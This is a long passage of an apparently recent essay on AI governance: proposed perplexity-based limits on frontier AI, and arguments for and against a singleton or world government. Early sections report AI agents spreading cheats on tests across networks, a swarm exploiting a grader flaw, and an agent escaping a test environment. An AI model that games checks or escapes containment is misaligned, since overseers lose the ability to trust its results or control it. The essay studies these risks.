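Cheating also spread without official approval. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Where the honest agents said nothing, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the first round after that, and 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

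Warnings helped if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

A real group of agents behaved similarly. According to the technology site tbreak, Google DeepMind set a swarm of AI agents to work on mathematical proofs, and one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The swarm used the flaw to clear the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected by auditing fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the others. In another incident, agents shared ways to cheat on a message board, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that an agent was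 unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

I would not conclude from this that AI powers would be bad at keeping treaties. Vaid's agents were teammates who couldn't punish anyone and had nothing to lose when another cheated, whereas a fisher loses his catch and a state may lose a war. The agents may also have copied cheats partly because a teammate's cheat showed them working code that passed an otherwise impossible test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit didn't always last either, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their next problem.

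The more transferable finding is that a breach does far more damage when it is visibly tolerated than when somebody challenges it at once. This would matter for any rivals who watch each other to see what is allowed.

### Attempts to limit AI in late 2026

AI companies and governments are now trying to agree on limits of their own. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Alerts could help members notice trouble sooner, but the agreement can't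 do much to restrain the rivalry between the two strongest states, because neither has signed it.

OpenAI has made a more ambitious proposal, for limited competition in almost exactly the sense used here. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to preserve competition between AI companies, which, according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, helps to "prevent a concentration of power". They also want the companies to agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit could rise, but only after developers had shown that their safeguards were good enough for the next step.

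#### Choosing what to measure

OpenAI suggests defining limits by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects major new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers commit to not crossing a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*).

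They may not have long to negotiate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A model series would take 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Models predict text in small pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predicted a passage equally well, with the same total score of 1,400, the one that divided it into 2,000 tokens would average 0.70 per token and the one that used 2,500 would average 0.56. The second would seem much closer to the limit. Measuring per character on a shared text would remove this particular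 problem.

#### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and misses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

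*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply from 凤凰网, gives two examples of this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

Companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. They might then leap ahead when the limit rose.

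*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that among freely downloadable models, capability at a given perplexity has risen about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier. If the most advanced private models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on pre-training perplexity would at best halve the speed of progress, though that would still be worthwhile. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) similarly calls the idea good but weaker than other ways of pacing AI.

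#### Who would check

Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These additions would make the limit harder to avoid, but they don't settle how to enforce it. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) observes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Downes (2026) reads their essay as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

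That is too harsh, because companies have already slowed some of their work without waiting for rivals to do the same. According to OpenAI, as Constantin reports, it suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a restricted test environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. But a company can slow down alone only while its rivals are not about to overtake it, which is why OpenAI wants the rules to apply to all companies.

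Enforcing common rules would require inspection. Kaplan warns that a company could make its perplexity look worse, at almost no cost, without weakening its model. Larsen and colleagues give the comic example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. An inspector would miss such tricks by looking only at published scores, but inspecting the training process would reveal secrets worth a great deal to competitors. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki admitted that publishing even OpenAI's past scores gave rivals a clearer picture of its position, but judged shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it. A company close to a decisive lead would have much more information that it wanted to keep from rivals.

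## What a singleton is and the argument for creating one

When AI companies discussed common limits in late 2026, nobody could make them comply. A singleton would have that power over everyone within its reach. Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

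A government of the whole Earth would not meet this definition if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it. Two singletons could exist in the same universe only if they were too far apart to affect each other.

### Testing the definition

| Case | Can it stop any challenger? | Does it control taxes and territory? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World state with the only armed forces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
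| Ruling AI that nobody can resist | Yes | Yes, if it wants to | Yes |
| Permanent alliance of the leading powers | Yes, if no member can leave | Yes, if it can settle its members' disputes | On those conditions |
| Self-enforcing moral code | Only if its followers reliably act against violators | Only if it is detailed enough | Possibly |
| Worldwide version of the United States under the Articles of Confederation | No | No | No |
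| Today's United Nations | No | No | No |

A moral code could also be a singleton, even though nobody is in charge of it, if everyone followed it and it was specific enough to coordinate what the whole world did. Bostrom imagines a code that tells its followers to favour one another. Suppose that followers trade only with followers and gain 3 from each trade, because they can trust each other, while everyone else gains 2 from each trade among themselves. If people meet at random, they gain more by joining once more than 40 per cent of the population follows the code. Self-interest would then spread it to everyone.

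In a comment on *Singletons Rule OK*, a 2008 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a reader called Russell objected that this definition is so broad that we already live in a singleton. But the EA Forum entry on singletons gives a useful test, that humanity must "behave roughly like a coherent agent", and today's shared norms don't pass it. Most governments condemn wars of conquest, for example, but they still fight some and arm themselves against others.

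The United States is harder to classify between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation joined thirteen states under a weak Congress. Assadi is unsure whether it was one state or many by Max Weber's definition, in which a state is a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate violence in its territory. It is clearer that a worldwide version of this arrangement would not have been a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because Congress could not levy taxes and had to ask the states for money and troops.

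The United Nations is weaker still. It has no army of its own, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto the use of force. Related bodies mostly work through incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps countries develop civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons. Assadi would call such organisations a world government if they could enforce their decisions directly.

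### World governments, hegemons and monocultures

A world government is only one kind of singleton, and a weak one might not be a singleton at all. A hegemon might not be one either. In ordinary speech, a hegemon is the strongest of several powers, and the others can still defy it on matters they care about. In the conflict models, a hegemon holds all the resources, but it is still not a singleton if rebels or outsiders can bring it down, as they sometimes do in Levine and Modica's model.

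A singleton also doesn't have to make everyone alike. It could contain a huge variety of people and societies pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thinks a singleton could form if all advanced cultures came to share the same fundamental values, but this depends on what the values are. A world of identical misers, for example, would be a monoculture but might not be a singleton, because the misers would still fight over gold.

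### The argument from selection

In the 2004 paper on human evolution, Bostrom argues for a singleton in roughly these steps:

1. Selection may by default destroy what people value.
2. Nobody can reliably prevent dangerous kinds of agent from arising, except perhaps by freezing society.
3. So society has to change what selection rewards.
4. A local power that does this will lose to rivals that don't.
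5. So only a singleton can do it.

Bostrom deliberately makes only a weak claim in the first step of the argument. He finds no strong reason either to expect or to rule out bleak futures of unconscious modules or joyless workers. The best objection is that patient agents could keep their values and act on them once the competition ended, but creating a singleton is one of the few ways it could end.

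Russell also suggested that there may be too little time for much evolution, since a civilisation starting from one star needs only about 73 doublings to fill 10²² of them. This is a fair point about the frontier if each colony simply doubles. But selection continues after a place is full, because software minds around a single star could replace one another millions of times without growing in number.

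### Could society keep dangerous agents from arising?

Random copying errors are the easy part of the problem. Uploads could compare each copy with the original before running it. If three independent checks each missed one error in a million, only one in 10¹⁸ would get past all of them. Designers could also encrypt the instructions of a self-copying machine so that almost any random change would stop it from working.

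The changes that come with learning and new abilities are much harder to prevent. A society might have to ban personal experiments, enhancement and any change in its own organisation to rule them out. Bostrom calls such a world "fossilized" and thinks it undesirable in itself. The society would also have to deal with the people alive today who would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

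A less drastic policy would be to screen only for the worst cases. Bostrom supports this as a supplement, and suggests laws against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values. AI might do the screening much better than any human inspector could, but it would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose one dangerous agent escapes notice in a population of 10 billion, and its descendants gain 1 per cent on everyone else in each generation. They would outnumber the rest after about 2,300 generations, which would take 44 years if each generation lasted a week.

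Forty-four years is long enough for somebody to notice and respond. But then society is making it harder for such agents to multiply, as well as preventing them from arising. Even perfect screening would still require coordination, since every country would have to use it.

### Taxes, subsidies and bans

In biology, a trait's fitness depends on the environment, which for a social creature includes other creatures. Laws and institutions already affect which people and organisations do well. For example, imprisoning thieves makes theft a worse way to earn a living, and granting patents makes invention a better one. Bostrom proposes using such rules deliberately, so that agents with worthwhile lives are the fittest in at least some places.

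The crudest method is for a government to ban minds from contracting out their mental functions, but this would sacrifice efficiency if specialised modules did many jobs better. Bostrom prefers to tax such outsourcing, subsidise whole, conscious minds, and keep bans for the most dangerous kinds of agent.

Suppose unconscious companies grow by 10 per cent a year, while people grow their wealth by 8 per cent because they spend some of it on enjoying life. If the two groups start out equal, after a century the people will have 16 per cent as much as the companies. Taxing a tenth of the companies' income and giving it to the people would let both grow at 9 per cent, provided the people invested the subsidy. If the companies were already nine times as rich, a 2 per cent tax would be enough to keep the people's share of the total at a tenth.

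Protecting people's share of the economy isn't always necessary, because they can become richer even as it shrinks. If people own half of an economy of 100 units, they have 50 units. If unfeeling robots enlarged the economy to 1,000 units and the people's share fell to a tenth, they would have 100. Bostrom would therefore leave harmless or useful agents alone, even if they had no worthwhile lives, and act only against those that threatened to take over others' resources.

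#### Would markets do this anyway?

An economist might object that none of this is necessary, because people who value enjoyment can pay for it themselves, and a government doesn't need to tax investment to make sure that people consume. Bostrom replies that markets might not protect these people from stronger rivals, keep their values from drifting or solve the free-rider problem in funding a future that everyone wants.

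Suppose each of a million people would pay $100 to guarantee that worthwhile lives still existed in the distant future, and $10 from each would be enough. All of them would gain if everyone paid. But one person's $10 is a millionth of the fund, so each can keep the money and hope that the others contribute.

A national government could solve the free-rider problem among its own citizens by taxing them, and could protect their property from one another. It could not do either for the whole world, so the same problems would arise between countries.

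#### The detour through war

If property rights broke down completely, the result might be a general war for resources. Bostrom thinks the alliances would be quite mixed, rather than pitting everyone who values a good life against ruthless opponents who win because they are more efficient. Coalitions would compete for uncommitted members, and people who valued enjoyment could offer their support in return for guarantees.

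Even a small group might have some bargaining power. If two coalitions each had 45 per cent of the world's strength, a group with the other 10 per cent could choose which of them would be stronger. The coalition it joined would have about a 60 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness, γ, was 2.

Today such a group would have to worry that the winners would later betray it. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might solve this commitment problem by letting their allies inspect their motives and make them permanent. The winning coalition would then protect all its members forever, including those who valued enjoyment.

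But this coalition would be a singleton, so Bostrom argues that it is better to create one directly than to reach one through a war that could kill everyone. The argument depends on a peaceful route being available. If the attempt to create a singleton itself started the war, the direct route would not avoid it.

### Why one country could not do it alone

A country could in principle tax and subsidise its own inhabitants in this way on its own. Bostrom objects that selection would then act on countries. Those that sacrificed some growth to protect worthwhile lives would fall behind those that didn't, until they abandoned the policy or no longer mattered.

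One reply is that such policies may not put a country at a disadvantage. Happy, curious people might be more inventive, and a pleasant country might attract talented immigrants. Bostrom accepts that a policy which maximised a country's productivity would not put it at a disadvantage. But then selection would already favour worthwhile lives, and there would be no need to subsidise them. The reply is therefore a reason to doubt that selection is dangerous, but it doesn't help a country whose values do make it less competitive.

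A better reply is that a country with a large lead could grow more slowly than its rivals for a long time before losing that lead. If it started ten times as large as its nearest rival and grew at 2.5 per cent a year while the rival grew at 3 per cent, it would stay ahead for about 470 years, which would give it time to negotiate. If the growth rates were 25 and 30 per cent, however, the lead would last only 59 years. Very strong defences would also help, because a country that nobody can conquer doesn't need to stay ahead.

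### Does it have to be a singleton?

A singleton has no outside competitors, so no rival can punish it for giving up some productivity. Bostrom therefore thinks it could protect worthwhile lives where a single country would fail. The obvious objection is that strong agreements between separate powers, or defences good enough to make rivals irrelevant, can also protect such lives.

Bostrom's easy answer about agreements depends partly on how "singleton" is defined. If the word means any arrangement that can solve global coordination problems, it is trivially true that only a singleton can solve them. The argument then gives no reason to prefer a world government to a very good treaty. It does show that the treaty would have to be as dependable as a government, with no member able to gain by leaving.

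Defence is a more serious exception, because communities behind perfect defences would not be coordinating at all. Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution seems too strong unless such defences are impossible. They may well be, but the 2004 paper doesn't show that they are.

A singleton is not sufficient either. Competition inside it could produce a faction strong enough to overthrow its constitution, so it has to regulate its own inhabitants besides having no outside rivals. It also has to last. Assadi points out that a world government could rule for a million years and then break up into competing states, having governed for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will support life.

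### The argument from catastrophe

The selection argument concerns a process that might take centuries. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a more urgent reason to want something like a singleton, because someone could invent a civilisation-destroying technology, a "black ball", at any time.

Bostrom considers four general ways to survive one. Humanity could restrict technology, change people's motives, or far more effectively police individuals or govern relations between states. The first two have limited promise because ending all invention would itself be a disaster, and changing most people's motives would not help if one person could cause a catastrophe. The more promising options are therefore policing and global governance.

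If there were a weapon that anyone could make at home, the police would have to stop people before they used it. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that watching the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

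Such policing would do little about a weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whichever state attacked first, because governments themselves would be the danger. An effective world authority could order every state to dismantle any such weapons, and could send its own inspectors to check. It might also keep some of the weapons itself, in case anyone cheated.

Some threats would require both policing and global governance. If one person could release a virus that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its residents would endanger everyone. Even if it refused for an admirable reason, such as a constitutional right to privacy, other states would have grounds to insist on monitoring.

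Bostrom doubts that the world could wait until it sees a black ball before building these institutions. Surveillance on this scale would take years to set up, but the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. The Cold War also gives little reason for confidence. Both superpowers knew they could destroy each other, and getting rid of most nuclear weapons would have reduced the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet after decades of effort, they had achieved only limited disarmament.

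In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns of the disadvantages of relying too much on governance. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows what remains to be invented. By Bostrom's reasoning, stronger governance becomes more attractive in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who gives it a 1 per cent chance should be much less willing to accept universal surveillance than someone who gives it 50 per cent.

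#### Would something weaker be enough?

The argument from catastrophe supports a narrower kind of power than the argument from selection does. The authority would need to be able to stop acts that almost everyone opposes and settle the few international disputes that could ruin civilisation. It would not need to control trade or most taxes, and could let states disagree about nearly everything else. Bostrom notes that a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough for this argument. That superpower might do nothing to protect worthwhile lives from competition.

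*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* considers a looser arrangement, a set of global institutions and norms that can settle disputes, build trust and reduce competition for security between great powers. It uses several theories of international relations to argue that humanity will probably come together under such a system if it doesn't die out first. This would support the hope that the present danger of extinction is temporary.

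Reducing the risk of extinction may not be enough. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. A looser system would have to keep lowering the risk, or give humanity time to build something more reliable.

### How little a singleton could do

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be much less noticeable than the enormous, meddling bureaucracy people often picture as a world government. A superintelligent machine, for example, might enforce a few background conditions, such as a ban on war, and otherwise leave the inhabitants to run their own affairs. It could permit risky social experiments because it would keep the power to step in if one turned out badly, and it could even encourage variety.

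How minimal a singleton could be depends on its purpose. To prevent wars between states, it might only need to watch armies and weapons factories. To stop people from making bombs in their kitchens, it would need to know what goes on in every kitchen. It might have few rules and arrest only one person in a million, but it would still be watching everyone.

To protect worthwhile lives from competition, tax collectors would also have to tell conscious minds from unconscious ones, and real enjoyment from a convincing imitation designed to earn the subsidy. If they used the wrong test, selection would favour whatever passed it. A singleton with this job would have to keep revising its rules as its inhabitants changed, so it is hard to see how it could stay in the background for long.

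### Holding together across space

Distance would make all of this harder. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, and one sent across the galaxy takes about 100,000. By the time a central government heard of a rebellion, the rebels might have settled hundreds of other stars.

Bostrom's solution is to give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of those laws would require colonists to give the same desire to any descendants they created. As technology improved, the laws would require stricter checks, so that the probability of defection would approach zero. The singleton could also postpone large-scale settlement until it had the technology to do this safely.

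The checks would have to be extremely reliable. If a singleton settled 100 billion stars and each colony had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming disloyal, it should expect 100,000 rebellions. To have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding any rebellion, it would need to reduce the risk per colony to about one in ten trillion.

How fast the chance of defection falls also matters. Suppose the number of new colonies doubles each generation. If the chance of defection halves each generation, the expected number of new rebellions stays constant, and rebellions continue for as long as the expansion does. If the chance instead falls to a quarter of its previous value each generation, the expected total never exceeds twice the expected number in the first generation.

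A few rebellions might not matter if loyal neighbours could contain them without waiting for orders. This would be easiest in the settled interior, where loyal colonies would surround the rebels. At the frontier, rebels could keep moving into empty space, and the singleton would need ships at least as fast as theirs to stop them.

### From the argument to a policy

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom does not conclude that people should start building a singleton. He treats the choice of policies to promote now as a separate question, even if selection leads to a terrible outcome that only a singleton could prevent. Creating a singleton would lower some risks and might raise others, including the risk of a permanent, worldwide tyranny.

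Suppose an attempt to create a singleton reduced the chance of ruinous competition from 30 to 10 per cent, but had a 25 per cent chance of ending in a devastating war or a permanent tyranny. Someone who considered these outcomes equally bad should oppose the attempt, even if they accepted every step of the argument from selection, because it would raise the total risk from 30 to 35 per cent. Hanson made a similar point in reply to *Singletons Rule OK*. He did not rule out wanting a singleton if people could choose what sort they got, but he was wary of the total war that might be needed to create one.

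Bostrom is equally cautious in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", where he offers no overall verdict on surveillance or world government and suggests starting with smaller steps. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines, which could be used to produce a dangerous virus. Such measures would address only some threats, but they would not require a world government.

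In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman argued that uncertainty about what is valuable is a reason to favour a singleton. A singleton that turned out to be a mistake could dissolve itself, whereas nobody could recall a wave of self-copying colonists once it had set out. This is a good reason not to let an uncontrolled race into space begin by default. But the singleton would dissolve only if whoever controlled it recognised the mistake and was willing to give up power.

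## Who would control a singleton and how it could fail

Bostrom argues for a singleton on the basis of what it could do with its power. His argument does not establish who would hold that power or what they would want.

### What "benevolent" requires

A benevolent singleton must have good aims, be competent enough to achieve them, and still have good aims after its last rival has gone. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of meeting all three would be only about 51 per cent.

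We can't judge a singleton's aims just by asking its subjects whether they are content. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a ruler with advanced AI could design the next generation of minds to approve of the regime. Such a dictator wouldn't need secret police, because nobody would want to rebel. The subjects' approval would be sincere, but we couldn't tell from it whether the ruler had preserved what earlier people valued.

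The more competent a world government is, the more it matters that its goals are good. Hanson has long worried that a world government might decay, commit civilisational suicide or forbid the settlement of space. These dangers once seemed remote to him because existing forms of government couldn't run a whole world for long. But Hanson invented *futarchy*, a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he admits that he had missed the most worrying case, in which futarchy works well but somebody gives it the wrong goal. A world futarchy given the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible and pleasing its residents might prevent rivals very effectively while its civilisation, though comfortable, shrank towards extinction.

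Suppose a competent singleton is worth 1 if its aims are good and −0.5 if they are bad, while an incompetent one soon collapses and leaves a world worth 0.3. A competent singleton is then better than an incompetent one only if the chance that its aims are good is above about 53 per cent.

The third requirement is the easiest to overlook, because every government so far has had rivals. People harmed by one government can sometimes move to another country. Ilya Somin, a legal scholar who supports globalisation, argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". They might still move between its provinces, if it let their policies differ, but they could not escape a policy it applied everywhere.

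### Permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Past totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China loosened its controls after Mao. In a draft he quoted on Econlib in 2005, Caplan asked whether their short duration was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck.

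His answer is mostly about succession. A totalitarian state alongside freer ones has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, but what those leaders see abroad can destroy their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no freer country to learn from or fall behind.

Isolation could make a regime last much longer. Suppose a new ruler takes over every 25 years and each has a 20 per cent chance of dismantling the system. The regime then has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of surviving 40 successions, or a thousand years. If isolation reduces each ruler's chance of dismantling the system to 1 per cent, the regime's chance of lasting that long rises to about 67 per cent. A ruler who didn't age would not need a successor.

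MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could also train an AGI to enforce its constitution, put it in charge of all military and police robots, and keep copies of it in many places.

A ruler wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure themselves for another twenty, then forty, and so on. Ten such periods would add up to more than 10,000 years.

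Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last for a thousand years or more, at 5 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a much lower estimate, but for totalitarianism that lasts forever, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Caplan's figure also covers futures in which no world government forms. If there were a one in four chance of one forming, and totalitarianism on this scale required it, his 5 per cent would imply a one in five chance that a world government, once formed, would lead to such totalitarianism. This second probability is the relevant one when deciding whether to create a world government, but Caplan doesn't give it. On Econlib (2008) he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario, though he thought unification might be a greater threat than the dangers it was supposed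 to prevent.

Defenders of world government reply that the alternative is dangerous too. Koenig-Archibugi's *World government is more desirable than you may think* observes that institutions based on the consent of states have not ended major wars, and that even well-governed democracies can start unjust ones. Herb Kahler, a reader, replied to Caplan's 2005 post that would-be despots usually justify extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world government would not have. He also thought that a constitution planned in advance would divide power better than an empire formed by conquest.

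The point about foreign enemies has some force, but despots can find enemies at home. Stalin's Great Terror of 1936 to 1938 killed around a million people, many of them members of his own party. Dividing power protects better, as long as no faction can gain sole control of the machines that enforce the division.

The kind of person who ends up in charge also matters. MacAskill expects people who seize total power to be more sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic than average. A dictator chosen by lottery might be safer than one who won power in a struggle. Either could give up power later, but the one who fought for it seems less likely to.

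### Good intentions and mistaken values

Decent founders could still make a terrible mistake permanent. If well-meaning Europeans had founded a world government in 1700 and made their moral views unchangeable, that government might still permit slavery today.

In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), MacAskill said that any single actor probably has the wrong moral conception, even after reflection. A supreme ruler would also reflect under bad conditions. People often improve their views because somebody they can't ignore disagrees with them, but a supreme ruler could ignore anyone who disagreed.

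New technology could remove other sources of moral change. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, it might stop in a society that designed its children to share its values or whose members lived forever. Individuals could also make their own beliefs permanent. A zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt, perhaps under pressure from other believers to prove his loyalty.

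The obvious remedy is for a singleton to promise to reconsider its decisions. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Expiry could also depend on the amount of computation rather than years, which would make sense if most citizens thought much faster than humans.

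But a singleton's promise to step aside has a commitment problem, since no outsider could enforce it. Rulers who sincerely believed that their values were right might also break the promise on principle, thinking it reckless to let a future majority choose fascism. The technology that could enforce a constitution forever could in principle enforce an expiry date, but the founders would have to set that date before they had the power to refuse.

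Separate powers can lock in bad values too. Each could use AGI to make its own constitution permanent, and if defence were strong enough, none could force another to change. The advantage over a mistaken singleton is that the powers would probably make different mistakes, so some people would live under better values and others might be able to learn from them.

### Lost experiments

Competition between governments also produces information about which solutions work. If 20 countries try different solutions to a problem, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of working, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one works, compared with 10 per cent for a world government that tries only one. The other countries can then copy what worked.

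Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, lists benefits of global governance. It can suppress war, make trade and migration easier, and support things that help everyone, such as innovation and limits on carbon dioxide. But as outside competition weakens, officials become freer to suppress dissent, entrench themselves and fight over the spoils. Mistakes in global policy also affect the whole world.

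Hanson adds a less familiar danger, which he calls rot. Large software systems accumulate connections between parts that were once separate, so each change becomes harder, until somebody discards the whole system and starts again. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way. Older firms tend to grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms innovate less than those with many. Competitors can replace a rotten firm, but a world government would have no competitors. Hanson doesn't claim to know whether global governance is more like a single firm or an open industry. He suggests that keeping it simple, with few connections between its parts, might help.

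A wise singleton could run its own experiments, as Bostrom suggests, perhaps by giving provinces different laws. This would address the loss of variety better than the loss of pressure to adopt better policies, because a government that discovers a better policy in one province can still ignore it if it threatens the government's friends. Competing countries ignore good examples too, but those that do so for long enough tend to fall behind.

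In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson expects stronger governance to make some places much better adapted and others much worse. He thinks this variation would be useful in the long run, but a single world government would give humanity only one result.

Whether one government or many is safer depends on how far the damage from a mistake spreads. Suppose any government has a 5 per cent chance of making a disastrous one, and that separate governments make their mistakes independently. These are the chances that the whole world suffers the disaster:

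| Kind of mistake | One world government | Twenty separate governments |
|---|---|---|
| Ruins only the territory of the government that makes it | 5% | Practically zero |
| Ruins everyone | 5% | 64% |

A bad farming policy belongs in the first row, and an escaped virus that kills billions belongs in the second. Hanson's criticism is strongest for the first kind of mistake, while Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about the second. A government with authority over only the second kind would prevent fewer useful experiments, but someone would have to stop it from extending that authority to the first kind.

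### Decay and new factions

Kant feared that a world state would be oppressive and weak. He wrote that laws lose their vigour as a government's range expands, and that a "soulless despotism" finally collapses into anarchy. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld reads him as objecting only to forming a world state by violence. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* disagrees, partly because Kant conceded that ordinary states usually began in violence too, so violent origins alone would not make a state despotic.

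A world government could be strong enough to oppress people without being strong enough to keep the peace. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that resistance to a global tyranny might produce endless civil wars, an objection summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*.

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the first serious world government to promise more than it can deliver and to inspire less loyalty than nations do, since nations often unite against outsiders. He thinks the experiment would end with many people vowing never to repeat it. But he also warns that a harmful world government could last because nobody outside could threaten it. Which outcome occurs probably depends on how well the government can control its own officials.

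Selection can continue among those officials, so a singleton that ended competition between states could still lose its values through competition within its own government. For example, a faction that cares only about its own influence might start with 1 per cent of government posts and grow by 2 per cent a year relative to everyone else, because its members always promote each other. It would hold half the posts after about 230 years.

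An AGI that enforced the founders' constitution might detect such a faction early, but it might also treat reformers as one. Protecting the constitution from corruption therefore makes any mistaken values in it harder to correct. A singleton would need some way to tell improvement from corruption, and people have never fully agreed on how to do that.

### The danger of the transition

Rousseau argued in the eighteenth century that creating a world government might do more harm than the government could ever make up for. States that expect to lose their independence have reason to fight while they still can, even if the new government would treat them fairly.

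Suppose an outside state can attack a project that is about to become a singleton, with a 50 per cent chance of success. A successful attack leaves the state independent but damaged, which it values at 0.8, and a failed attack leaves it with nothing, so attacking is worth 0.4. If the state holds back, the singleton may keep its promise to respect the state's sovereignty, which would be worth 0.7 to the state, or break it, which would be worth 0.1. The state will hold back only if it thinks the singleton is more likely than not to keep its promise.

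Generous terms would help. *How to Make the Future Better* argues that a leading country should prefer 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie. This is right if the country values each extra slice less than the last. A country with linear utility, which values every slice the same, would value the two options equally, and might prefer to gamble if sharing also meant giving up control.

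### When an AI project becomes a government

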